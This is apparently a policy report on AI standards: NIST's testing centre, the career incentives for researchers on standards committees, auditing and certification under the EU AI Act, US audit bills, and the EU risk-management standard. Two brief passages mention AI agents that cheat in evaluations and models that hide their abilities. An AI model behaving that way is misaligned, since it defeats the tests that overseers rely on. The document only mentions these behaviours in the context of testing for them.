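The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

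The administration wants to spend more on the centre and less on NIST as a whole. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the 2027 request would raise the centre's budget from about $11 million to $28 million, though the House Science Committee puts the new figure at $27 million. NIST's overall budget would fall by 54%, or by 28% excluding projects that individual members of Congress requested. The House's June version proposed a smaller overall cut but slightly less money for the laboratories than the administration wanted. NIST could therefore have more money for testing models but less for the laboratory staff who prepare standards.

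Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cyber advisers. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit technology companies, while others think the connection could bring the centre more attention and money. By August, Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The centre still publishes guidance on methods, such as the uplift draft, but this doesn't replace test results.

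A bill in Congress could make the centre's future more secure by establishing it in law. A House committee advanced the bill, proposed by Representative Jay Obernolte, in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's text uses the name "Center for AI Security and Innovation" (House Science Committee, 2026), so the centre may be renamed again.

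The centre's current remit affects which arguments are likely to succeed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* tells it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to resist foreign rules that it considers burdensome. A proposal for a better test of cyberattack skills fits that remit well, while a call for new limits on AI companies probably doesn't. Some work on misaligned AI still fits, since the centre has written about agents that cheat in evaluations. An expert could present a test for such cheating as a way to make other tests more reliable.

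### How NIST's work reaches standards, laws and companies

Zero drafts are the most direct route from NIST into an international standard, though NIST staff can also join SC 42's work through ANSI. Material also moves from international standards into NIST's work, as ITI's reference to an ISO/IEC table shows. But the centre's instructions also call for American "dominance" of international standards, which could make other countries more suspicious of even a good text from NIST.

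State laws can give NIST's guidance legal weight by referring to it. Texas law offers a defence to companies that find their own violations, and that defence refers to the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile. If NIST revises the profile, the benchmark in Texas changes without a new vote by legislators. A successful comment on a revision could therefore affect what a company has to show in court. California's 2025 law on advanced AI is less specific, requiring large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks.

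Companies also use the framework voluntarily to organise risk reviews or answer customers' questions. Researchers and others have adapted it for particular kinds of AI. For example, researchers at Berkeley wrote a profile for general-purpose models. Because NIST doesn't certify users, it is hard to tell whether a company has changed its practices or only copied the framework's headings.

Government purchasing may have a stronger effect. The centre has an agreement to support AI evaluations during procurement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. Pillsbury expects the agent work to influence purchasing requirements and financial supervision. Companies can also supply tests. In October 2026 Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services, published a chemistry benchmark in partnership with the centre. The benchmark should help agencies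 judge the risks of models they might use, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). If agencies start to rely on such tests, developers that want federal contracts will have to take them seriously, even if NIST's guidance remains voluntary.

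## Why standards work fits poorly with a research career

A researcher can spend three years on an AI standard and add nothing to her publication list. Universities mostly hire and promote people for original papers that carry their names. Standards list no authors, as Radauer, Baronowski and colleagues (2022) point out in *Scoping study for supporting the development of a code of practice*, a report for the European Commission covering all fields of research.

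### What each career rewards

| | Research post | Standards committee |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Named authors and citations | Usually no names on the document |
| New ideas | A paper needs a new result | A clause needs agreement, which is easier to reach on a familiar method |
| Time to a result | Often less than a year for a conference paper | Up to three years or more |
| Openness | Authors can share drafts and data | Drafts are usually confidential |
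| Sign of success | Other researchers build on the work | Companies and auditors use the text |

Standards bodies could name authors. DIN lists them on its DIN SPECs, short specifications that don't need full consensus, and the IETF puts authors' names on its documents. Credit for a full standard would be harder to divide, because one person may write the first draft and 30 others change it. But physics journals have the same problem with papers by hundreds of people, and they print all the names.

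Because drafts are confidential, even informal credit is hard to get. A candidate for a lectureship can't show the panel the clause she improved or the version it replaced. She can list her committee and her role, and ask the convenor for a letter describing her work.

### How four researchers would fare

Newcomers need a long time to become useful. One of the 50 experts on AI standards interviewed for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) estimated that it takes more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process.

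For a doctoral student, that is half of a three-year degree. Active membership of a working group would also take about 50 days a year, nearly a quarter of her working time. Her examiners will judge her thesis, and a clause she writes for a standard can't replace a chapter of it. She would do better to comment on one draft close to her thesis topic.

A researcher on a two-year contract would have about six months left by the time she knew the process. Her next job depends on recent papers, and her next employer may not let her stay on the committee. Radauer and colleagues warn that when a project ends and its researchers move on, the committee may have nobody left who can answer questions about a document or revise it.

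Tenured professors have the job security to wait for a result, and they can take on leading roles, as James Davenport's post as a JTC 21 convenor shows. But the work still leaves them less time for the papers and grant applications that their research groups may depend on. They could send junior colleagues instead, but that would pass the career risk to people with less job security.

An industrial researcher needs a public record less, because her manager knows what she did. According to the European Commission, France's research tax credit covers employees' time in official standards meetings. Her difficulty is more likely to be deciding what to keep secret. Several of the project teams that Radauer and colleagues studied struggled to choose which results to share with a committee and which to keep for commercial use.

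Researchers at the companies building the most advanced models may have the least encouragement to work on standards. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that several of these companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from formal standards work. The companies had no tradition of taking part and preferred faster organisations, such as industry consortia.

### Why researchers join or stay away

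The best evidence on researchers' motives comes from other fields. In *Why researchers aren't standardizing*, Blind and Gauch (2007) used responses from more than 500 researchers in the European Union and concluded that very few were actively involved in standardization.

*Publishing, patenting, and standardization* (2018) reports a survey of 129 researchers at BAM, Germany's federal institute for materials research and testing. Publishing was a basic part of their job, and commercial aims drove patenting. Those who worked on standards did so mainly because they valued the work for its own sake.

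Among more than 600 BAM researchers, those who produced more high-quality scientific publications were less likely to sit on standards committees, while those who wrote more technical and industry-oriented papers were more likely to. Committee work may take time away from the best papers, or the people who write those papers may be less interested in standards. BAM's work is unusually close to standards, since testing materials is part of its purpose. A computer science department probably gives its staff less encouragement to join committees.

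Evidence from AI is thinner. *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation* (Caetano and Amirabdollahian, 2024) reports a poll of 25 people at workshops for EU-funded research projects and others interested in AI standards. Only ten answered the questions about specific standards. Some participants named a lack of resources, a lack of training and access to technical committees as obstacles. The poll is too small to show how common these problems are, and people with no interest in standards would not have come.

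One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted people whom large technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. An academic with a full teaching load is probably closer to the second group. Other interviewees complained that people who attended irregularly reopened questions the group had almost settled. A committee therefore has some reason to prefer members who can attend every meeting, even if someone who comes occasionally knows more about the science.

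Corporate Europe Observatory's count of JTC 21 members showed that some academics do join. A European Commission survey, whose second edition began in December 2025, may provide newer figures on researchers. It includes standards experts and research organisations, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European Commission launches second edition of the European Standardization Panel Survey* (2025), though it isn't specific to AI.

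Committees need more of these people. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that SC 42's members mostly lack deep technical expertise in AI compared with the staff of government AI safety institutes. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and SC 42 has grown since then.

### When an evaluation is ready for a standard

Even a researcher with plenty of time may find that her subject isn't ready to be standardized. A standard needs a test that two laboratories can run on the same system with comparable results. The test also has to remain useful for years, but AI researchers often replace their tests as models change.

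One simple test for a language model that shortlists job applicants is the American "four-fifths rule", under which a group's selection rate may indicate discrimination if it is below 80% of the most favoured group's rate. If the model selected 30% of the men and 25% of the women, it would pass, because the women's rate is 83% of the men's.

That result means little if the tester used only a few CVs. The table shows the range of true ratios consistent with the result, at 95% confidence and assuming that each decision is independent.

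| CVs from each group | Measured ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83% | 53% to 131% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 72% to 96% |
| 10,000 | 83% | 79.6% to 87% |

The intervals come from the standard formula for the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio, √((1−p)/(np) + (1−q)/(nq)), where p and q are the two selection rates and n is the number of CVs in each group. For the whole interval to lie above 80%, the tester would need about 12,300 CVs from each group. The main expense would be collecting that many realistic CVs, since running them through a model costs little. A committee would have to decide whether a pass requires the whole interval to clear the limit or only the measured ratio.

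It would also have to settle several other questions:

- **What counts as fair:** equal selection rates and equal error rates are different goals, and a model can meet one but not the other. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report on bias, avoids the problem by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy, Roberts and Ziosi note.
- **What to test:** the same model may choose differently when an employer changes the instructions. The standard has to say whether the test applies to the model alone or to the finished recruitment tool.
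- **Which outputs to check:** a language model also writes text. It could select men and women at equal rates but describe the women less favourably.
- **Where to set the limit:** one interviewee said that a system following the four-fifths rule would be illegal to deploy in Britain because of its equality law.
- **How long a result lasts:** a developer may update the model soon after the test.

Researchers can answer some of these questions, such as how many CVs to use or how much the instructions matter, and the answers could make good papers. But experiments can't settle which of two ideas of fairness to use, and Davenport thought a standards committee shouldn't make that decision.

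Roberts and Ziosi chose fairness partly because it is a relatively mature subject in AI policy. Newer evaluations, such as tests of whether a model hides its abilities, are probably further from being ready for standardization.

They conclude that formal standards bodies should concentrate on well-established problems and leave detailed test methods to faster organisations, such as AI safety institutes and MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks. For the CV test, an ISO standard could require companies to test for bias and report the sample size and confidence interval, while another organisation maintained the CVs and updated the method.

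This division of labour makes sense, and it would let researchers keep working on methods that are still changing. But if the standard doesn't name a test, a company could choose an easy one. The committee would at least need to set conditions for an acceptable test, and it would need people who understand evaluations to write them.

### Credit in promotion and research assessment

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on standardisation in the European Research Area* (March 2023) recommends, but doesn't require, that universities count standards work in promotion and research assessment. It also recommends training researchers and teaching staff in technology transfer offices, which help turn research into products, to advise on standards.

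In 2025, the European Commission surveyed 336 respondents about this code and three others on making use of research, and reported that they found the codes helpful and used them. But a university can use a code to plan a training course without changing how it promotes people. It is still unclear whether any researcher has won a promotion because of the code.

Universities that want to give credit also have to decide what to measure. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on a Code of Practice on standardisation* (2023) suggests measures including committee seats, committees chaired, contributions to new or revised standards, and "standard-essential publications". Seats are easy to count, but someone can hold one and do very little. Counting contributions would encourage researchers to split one comment into several.

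Standard-essential publications are papers that a standard cites. Counting them fits a system that already counts citations, and researchers whose papers are cited may well have helped with the standard. But the count would also reward researchers who never attended a meeting, and it would miss someone who spent two years turning another person's paper into a workable clause. The code sensibly recommends written accounts of the work alongside the numbers.

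Roberts and Ziosi suggest that standards bodies should credit academic contributions much as citations do. This would probably help more than another indicator, because promotion panels already know how to interpret a named contribution, but the standards bodies would have to publish contributors' names. The EU's October 2026 proposal to list the stakeholders behind each standard would help individual researchers only if the list included people as well as organisations.

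### Paid time and secondments

Paying for a researcher's time helps her take part in standards work, but it doesn't make that work count towards promotion. Demand for such funding is high. In mid-2025, StandICT.eu (2025) received a record 120 applications for one round of fellowships and funded 42. The fellows' published profiles at least give them evidence of what they did.

Short grants are a poor fit for standards work because a researcher may spend the whole grant learning the process. Several of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees wanted small, ongoing grants for academics and for participants from poorer countries, but saw few examples.

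A secondment lets a researcher work at another organisation for a fixed period while her employer or a grant keeps paying her. NIST's guest researcher posts can work this way. A university could also postpone her promotion review by the length of the secondment, as many already do for parental leave. Otherwise, after a year away, she returns with fewer papers than her colleagues and the same deadline.

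### Research and papers that feed a standard

A research team can plan for a standard from the start. Radauer and colleagues drew on survey replies from 1,020 EU-funded projects and studied 40 of them in detail. They recommend that teams first check whether the field needs a standard, then include someone with committee experience and give the standards work its own tasks and budget. The survey went only to projects that already had some involvement with standards, so the advice is based on teams that had found a way to take part.

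Research projects tend to end before the standard is finished, so some teams used a series of grants to stay involved. Others wrote a CEN workshop agreement, a lighter document that doesn't need full consensus and can be ready before the grant ends. However, the responsible committee can ignore the agreement, leaving the researchers with little more than another report. An AI team should therefore find out whether JTC 21 or SC 42 wants such an agreement before spending a year writing one.

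Some teams get help from HSbooster.eu, an EU-funded advice service. According to Caetano and Amirabdollahian, it put KINAITICS, a project on AI and cybersecurity, in touch with relevant working groups. Researchers at IDERHA, a health data project that also develops AI for lung cancer, both helped extend standards and had their main results accepted as a full conference paper, but the standards were for health data rather than AI itself.

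Committee work can also be the subject of a paper. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes how its authors helped extend SPDX, an open standard for listing what a piece of software contains, to cover AI models and datasets. Practitioners resisted early drafts that tried to record every detail of an AI system, and irregular participation often left important tasks unfinished. The paper uses these problems as the basis for advice to other groups.

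SPDX's open process made such a paper easier to write. A member of JTC 21 would have to leave out confidential drafts and discussions, or get permission to use them. She can mostly avoid this problem by publishing her own experiments before bringing them to the working group. A study of how many CVs a bias test needs, for example, would count as research even if the committee rejected her clause.

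## Moving from standards work into auditing, certification and regulation

Universities give little credit for standards work, but organisations that check AI systems can use what a drafter has learned. Someone who has argued over a clause for two years knows what it requires and how companies may try to get round it. The number of these jobs depends on who has to do the checking, and EU law leaves much of it to the companies themselves.

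### The chain from a standard to a certificate

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate pays a certification body to send auditors, who read records, interview staff and report any requirement the company has failed to meet. If the body issues a certificate, its auditors return for regular checks.

A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, checks that certification bodies are competent and impartial. They can also work without accreditation, so a customer who relies on a certificate should check whether the body that issued it was accredited to do so.

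EU law adds a separate chain for high-risk AI systems.

| Who checks | What they check | Against what |
|---|---|---|
| Certification body | How an organisation manages AI | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Accreditation body | The certification body | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 |
| Notified body | A high-risk AI system and its provider's quality management | The AI Act |
| Notifying authority | The notified body | Article 31 of the AI Act |

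A notified body can apply for designation without accreditation. In the last step, the Commission and other member states have two weeks to object if the body is accredited and two months if it relies on other evidence. These rules appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

### What an auditor needs to know

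ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general rules for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for those that certify AI management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that the additional rules are needed because AI certification is a new market that requires its own competence criteria. EVS, Estonia's national standards body, lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency among the subjects that make AI audits different (*New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems*, 2025).

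The final draft that ISO/IEC (2025) put to a vote separates generic technical competence from the specific competence that a certification body must determine. For example, a team auditing a hospital that uses AI to read scans would need different knowledge from one auditing a bank's credit model. Auditors must also demonstrate their knowledge and experience.

The draft also allows certification bodies to bring in individual outside experts, so a specialist could join an audit before qualifying as an auditor. Its compulsory annex on audit time should make it harder for these bodies to compete by offering very short audits.

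Accreditation applies to the certification body, which has to satisfy itself that each of its auditors is competent, so a training course alone doesn't make anyone an accredited auditor.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate leaves out

Suppose a developer tests whether its language model can help with cyberattacks. An auditor can check that the developer has a procedure for the test, that qualified staff ran it and that a manager considered the result before release, but doesn't have to repeat the test. If the testers used weak prompts and missed a dangerous ability, the developer could still hold a valid certificate.

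The certificate's scope may also cover only some of the company's work. At a company with many sites, auditors may visit only a sample of them. The company can also release a new model between audits. A customer who wants to know whether a particular model is safe should therefore ask for test results for that version as well as the certificate.

### Which systems need outside assessment

The AI Act requires much less outside assessment than its long list of high-risk uses might suggest.

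| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the relevant cited standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Other Annex III uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider |
| AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product law requires |

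A public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place when a biometric system will be used by police, immigration or asylum authorities, or by an EU institution, so some of the technical work will be in government.

Late standards create work for notified bodies that assess biometric systems. So far the Commission has cited only EN 18286, which doesn't cover the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15, so providers would need an outside assessment if the rules applied today. Once the Commission cites, without restrictions, standards that cover those articles, providers that follow them can assess their own systems. Finishing the standards will therefore remove some of the assessment work that JTC 21's experts might otherwise have moved into.

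The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment protects people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

The Omnibus confirmed that manufacturers don't need an outside assessment just because a product contains high-risk AI. Some product laws let manufacturers skip this assessment if they follow harmonised standards. For products containing high-risk AI, they can now do so only if they also follow standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

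Most notified-body jobs in AI will probably involve products such as medical devices, where outside assessment is already common. The work should recur, because certificates last at most five years for AI in Annex I products and four years for Annex III systems. A substantial modification also requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned and documented the change at the initial assessment.

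### How many notified bodies are ready

The Commission must publish and update a list of the bodies designated under the Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 35*. Few bodies had probably been designated by mid-2026, because a country can't designate notified bodies until it has a notifying authority. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted only nine member states that had named both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority by 17 June, ten months after the deadline.

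Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, had warned of a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices. Its members would benefit from faster designation, so they have an interest in saying so. But EU legislators also acknowledged in the Omnibus that countries had been slow to set up their assessment systems.

The Omnibus is meant to speed this up by letting a body apply for designation under the AI Act and a product law together, where the product law allows it. Bodies already designated under the product laws must apply under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, six months before the requirements for AI in products begin to apply. Their preparations could create jobs well before then.

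A designation covers only certain types of AI system, so a job applicant should ask which types the body has applied for. The engineer in Leeds should also ask where the body is established, because a notified body must be legally established in an EU country or in a country that has an agreement with the EU. A British testing company might therefore employ her for this work through an EU subsidiary.

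### Five jobs for a standards expert

The law and the standards describe much of the work in these jobs, although employers combine the duties in different ways.

| Job | Main work | What drafting experience supplies | What else the job needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Checks records, interviews staff and reports failures | Knowledge of what each clause requires | Audit training and supervised audits |
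| Certification scheme designer | Decides what a certificate covers and what evidence it needs | Practice in writing requirements that people can check | Knowledge of accreditation rules and audit costs |
| Compliance lead | Turns laws and standards into company procedures | Early knowledge of requirements and exceptions | Experience of managing projects and persuading product teams |
| Evaluator | Designs and runs tests on AI systems | Practice in defining terms and pass criteria | Programming, statistics and hands-on testing |
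| Regulator's technical adviser | Assesses notified bodies and investigates systems | Understanding of how standards relate to the law | Knowledge of legal procedure and evidence |

An auditor has to apply the published text, even if she argued for something stricter in the working group. Former drafters may find this difficult. An auditor may remember that the group meant "test" to include a test by an outside party, but if the standard doesn't say so, she can't fail a company for relying only on its own tests.

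Of these jobs, designing a certification scheme is the most similar to drafting standards. Someone designing a scheme for tools that shortlist job applicants has to settle much the same questions as a committee standardising the CV test, but also has to keep the certificate cheap enough for companies to buy.

Compliance leads will probably have the widest choice of employers, because providers assess most Annex III systems themselves. Those providers need someone to compile the technical documentation, check it against the Act and prepare the declaration that the system complies. Under the Act, the provider takes responsibility for compliance when it draws up that declaration, so a compliance lead needs enough authority to delay a release.

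According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, notified bodies examine both the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation, so they need both auditors and evaluators. The AI Act also requires them to have permanent access to staff with experience of the relevant AI systems and data. It requires them to take part in European standards work, be represented in it or keep up with the relevant standards, which gives them a reason to employ someone who already sits on JTC 21.

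Notifying authorities need experts in information technology, AI and law to judge whether a notified body is competent. For example, an expert might check whether a body that wants to assess face recognition systems has anyone who can compare error rates across groups of people. The EU AI Act bars the authority from selling consultancy or doing the assessments itself, so this job has fewer commercial pressures than the others.

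Some experts have combined standards work with jobs in this field, including Hallensleben at Resaro, which tests AI systems for clients, and Koene at the consulting firm Ernst & Young. Committee experience may not be what got them these jobs, since some firms send people they already employ to committees.

The engineer in Leeds could probably move into evaluation most easily, because she already tests models for a bank. To become an auditor, she could take a course and then join audits as a technical expert. A lawyer from the same committee would be better placed to become an adviser to a regulator or a compliance lead. Someone who has only drafted standards would find evaluation the hardest field to enter, because writing a pass criterion is very different from running the test.

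### US proposals for outside evaluators

In the United States, two proposals would create work checking the most advanced models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced one, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. It is separate from Obernolte's bill on NIST's testing centre. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote the other and circulated it in Congress. Politico published the confidential draft in October.

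The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two outside roles. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire an "independent verification organization".

| | FRONTIER Act: compliance auditor | FRONTIER Act: verification organisation | Anthropic's draft: evaluator |
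|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Has the developer followed its own safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? | Do the models and the company's practices pose a catastrophic risk? |
| Entry | Proven competence, but no licence | Government licence | Registration, but no licence |
| Independence | No financial interest between auditor and developer; pay can't depend on the result | Proven independence from the AI industry; disclosure of funding | The developer can pay, if payment doesn't depend on the result |

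To get a licence, an organisation would have to submit its test methods and the technical qualifications of its staff. It could lose the licence if its methods became obsolete. It could also lose it if models it had verified turned out not to control catastrophic risk well enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

Anthropic's draft bill would place fewer requirements on evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that they could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group,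 predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

Bullock's concern is reasonable, because the developer chooses the evaluator and benefits from an easy assessment. The FRONTIER Act partly shares this problem, since its compliance auditors need no licence either. But verification organisations have a reason to refuse a client who wants an easy pass, because the government can revoke their licences. Fathom, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that licensed organisations can compete to improve their methods without Congress having to write one test into law.

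Licensing works only if the government employs people who can judge those methods. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for doing little to set up the office that would issue the licences. That office would need technical advisers. The bill also provides for expert panels to advise on licences in relation to particular catastrophic risks, and a specialist in biological or cyber risk could serve on one.

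After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part of its draft that overrides state laws, and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other problems. OpenAI has backed mandatory independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act was still in committee in early September, so it is too early to plan a career around it.

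Even if the bill passes, the top tier will contain few developers. Verification organisations would have to report on each at least every six months, so six developers would need at least 12 reports a year. Each report could occupy a large team, but the market would still be small. A small group with a useful test could enter it as a subcontractor, though it would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

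### Conflicts of interest after drafting

An expert who helps write a requirement may later earn money from it. She could argue for compulsory third-party testing and then join a testing company, or leave a clause vague and then charge companies to explain it. The conflict of interest can begin while she is still drafting, if she already has such work in mind.

Committees still have good reason to include assessors, who know which records companies can produce and which requirements two auditors would interpret differently. A clause that requires outside testing creates work for every qualified laboratory, so one drafter's employer may gain little. The conflict of interest is more serious if the clause requires a method that only the drafter's employer sells.

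EU law accepts that notified bodies will take part in writing standards, and mainly restricts what they do for clients. A notified body, its senior managers and its assessors may not help design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, or do consultancy that could conflict with their independence. The engineer in Leeds could therefore help write a standard and later assess companies that use it, but she couldn't sell advice on high-risk systems while working as an assessor. She needs to decide between assessing and advising before she takes on clients.

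ISO/IEC 42006 also has a section on conflicts of interest for certification bodies. Another safeguard is to keep the people who do an assessment from making the final decision. The AI Act requires this of notifying authorities when they assess notified bodies.

The FRONTIER Act would go further on independence from the industry. Verification organisations would have to report their funding and audit their own staff and leaders for ties to AI companies. The person responsible for each assessment would have to certify that the organisation had no conflicts of interest. Congress's audit office would report every year on the organisations' independence, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Depending on how regulators define independence, these rules could exclude standards experts who have recently worked for an AI developer.

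None of these safeguards deals directly with an expert who is negotiating a new job while still drafting. A waiting period between drafting a standard and selling services based on it would reduce the temptation, but it would also keep some of the most knowledgeable people out of auditing during the standard's first years, when few others understand it. Disclosure has fewer drawbacks. If a testing company offers the engineer a job, she should tell the convenor and her national committee before the group discusses who has to do the testing.

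## What safety-minded experts have tried to write into AI standards

An auditor can only check what a standard requires, so safety-minded experts have tried to change the requirements. Drafts are confidential, so it is hard to prove who wrote a particular sentence. But slides, newsletters and enquiry drafts show what some experts proposed and what the text looked like afterwards.

### Risk to the organisation and risk to people

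The biggest change so far is in JTC 21's standard on risk management, and it concerns what "risk" means.

ISO generally treats risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's guidance on AI risk, applies this approach to companies that develop or use AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 also centres on the organisation. In the AI Act, risk combines the probability and severity of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and a company's profits don't reduce it.

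The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service, examined this difference early on. Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023) found in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* that international standards only partly covered the Act's requirements. A later JRC brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, describes managing risks to an organisation's objectives as fundamentally different from managing risks to individuals. It adds that a document containing only guidance can't give a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 23894 contains only guidance, so it would have been unsuitable even if it had defined risk differently.

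Commission and JRC officials presented these points in a public webinar in May 2024. Their slides, *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (European Commission, 2024), list four problems with ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001: their aims and definitions, their focus on organisations rather than products, too few firm requirements, and gaps in technical coverage.

### An example where the two approaches disagree

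Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool treats long sick leave as a lack of experience, so it wrongly rejects about 300 qualified people a year. A redesign would fix this for €200,000. The company expects to sell the tool for three more years. It estimates a 5% chance each year of losing a discrimination case, which would cost €1 million.

| | Risk to the company's objectives | Risk to people under the AI Act |
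|---|---|---|
| What the company counts | Expected legal costs of €150,000 over three years | About 900 people wrongly rejected over three years |
| What it compares this with | The €200,000 redesign | Whether a redesign is technically feasible |
| Decision | Leave the tool as it is | Redesign the tool |

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to first remove or reduce the risk through design, as far as technically feasible. The provider must then add controls for whatever it can't remove, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. So this company can't leave the fault in place and put a warning in the manual.

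Most of the rejected applicants will never find out why they were turned down. That lowers the company's legal risk, but JTC 21's draft counts an interference with someone's rights whether or not the person is aware of it.

A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 might still redesign the tool, because it has to assess the tool's effects on people and may have a strict policy on discrimination. But the standard lets the company decide how much those effects should count.

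The gap between the two approaches grows with the size of the harm, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth €1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of causing an accident that does €1 trillion of damage. Its own expected loss is at most €10,000 a year, while the expected damage to everyone is €10 million a year. So the definition of risk matters to people worried about catastrophes as well as to those worried about discrimination.

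### How the European text changed

- **February 2024:** CEN and CENELEC publish ISO/IEC 23894 as a European standard, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894* (2024) records.
- **May 2024:** The Commission presents its objections to ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001.
- **By September 2024:** JTC 21 has refused to develop its risk management standard jointly with ISO and IEC, because of "the specificities of the European context", according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).
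- **December 2025:** The working group finishes a draft and sends it to the Commission, with a revised scope awaiting approval.
- **May 2026:** The enquiry draft, prEN 18228, defines risk as the Act does and excludes risks that organisations themselves face.

ISO's approach remains only in a one-page informative annex. ISO/IEC 23894 is still a European standard, and CEN and CENELEC also held an enquiry on adopting ISO/IEC 42001. Neither standard gives a company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

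Commission officials probably did the most to bring this about. The definition was already in the Act, and they could refuse to cite a standard that didn't follow it. The draft takes its wording from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an older guide to writing safety standards, which the Commission had named in its slides as a match for the Act.

Experts in JTC 21 still had to turn the definition into a workable process. In 2024 they set up three groups, one each on terminology, what makes a risk acceptable, and fitting the standard to existing risk frameworks. Equinet, a network of national equality bodies, contributed documents on human oversight and its place in risk management. ETUC worked on both the risk management and the quality management standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. Like AI safety researchers, both organizations wanted the standard to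 protect people outside the company. There is no public evidence of whose arguments changed the text.

The revised scope also left some things out. The earlier version, quoted in ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), covered impacts on "individuals, organisations, markets and society at large", as well as methods for judging whether a set of measures achieves an acceptable level of risk. The May 2026 draft refers only to health, safety and fundamental rights, and its scope no longer mentions those methods. The new scope addresses only providers, while the old one also addressed people who use AI or are affected by it, according to a Slovenian summary that iTeh Standards still shows beside the draft.

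The draft still covers harm on a very large scale. It defines harm as injury to a person or group, or interference with their rights. Damage to the environment or critical infrastructure counts if it can lead to either kind of harm. An AI system that distorted a market without injuring anyone or affecting their rights would probably fall outside the standard.

The draft can still change. Its companion on quality management, EN 18286, received 1,288 comments and failed its enquiry in January 2026 because too few countries, representing too small a share of the population, voted in favour. Because it failed, CEN-CENELEC couldn't skip the Formal Vote, and the working group had to revise the text before it passed in June.

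### The risk catalogue

The Act requires providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so a list of known AI risks in the standard could affect what they have to consider. In early 2024, CEN-CENELEC slides listed a planned standard called "AI Risk Management (and Risk Catalogue)". According to ETUC, by May the working group intended the catalogue to be an annex listing sources of AI risk, the harm each could cause and possible measures against it.

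Koen Holtman, an AI alignment researcher who took part through the Netherlands, wrote a style guide for people who wanted to contribute to it. Committee members could share the guide freely, unlike the draft. Outside researchers could use the guide to write an entry in the right form, then give the entry to an expert inside JTC 21 to submit. In 2025 the AI Standards Hub also held a workshop to collect views on the risk management standard from outside the committee, according to ETUC's *STAND Newsletter* (2025).

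The AI Standards Lab, where Holtman also works, produced a much larger collection, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis et al., 2024). It covers general-purpose AI, describes each risk source and measure separately, and doesn't follow the wording of any one law. The lab put it in the public domain and avoided text that others hold copyright in, so a committee can copy entries straight into a standard, which it can't simply do with paragraphs from a journal article.

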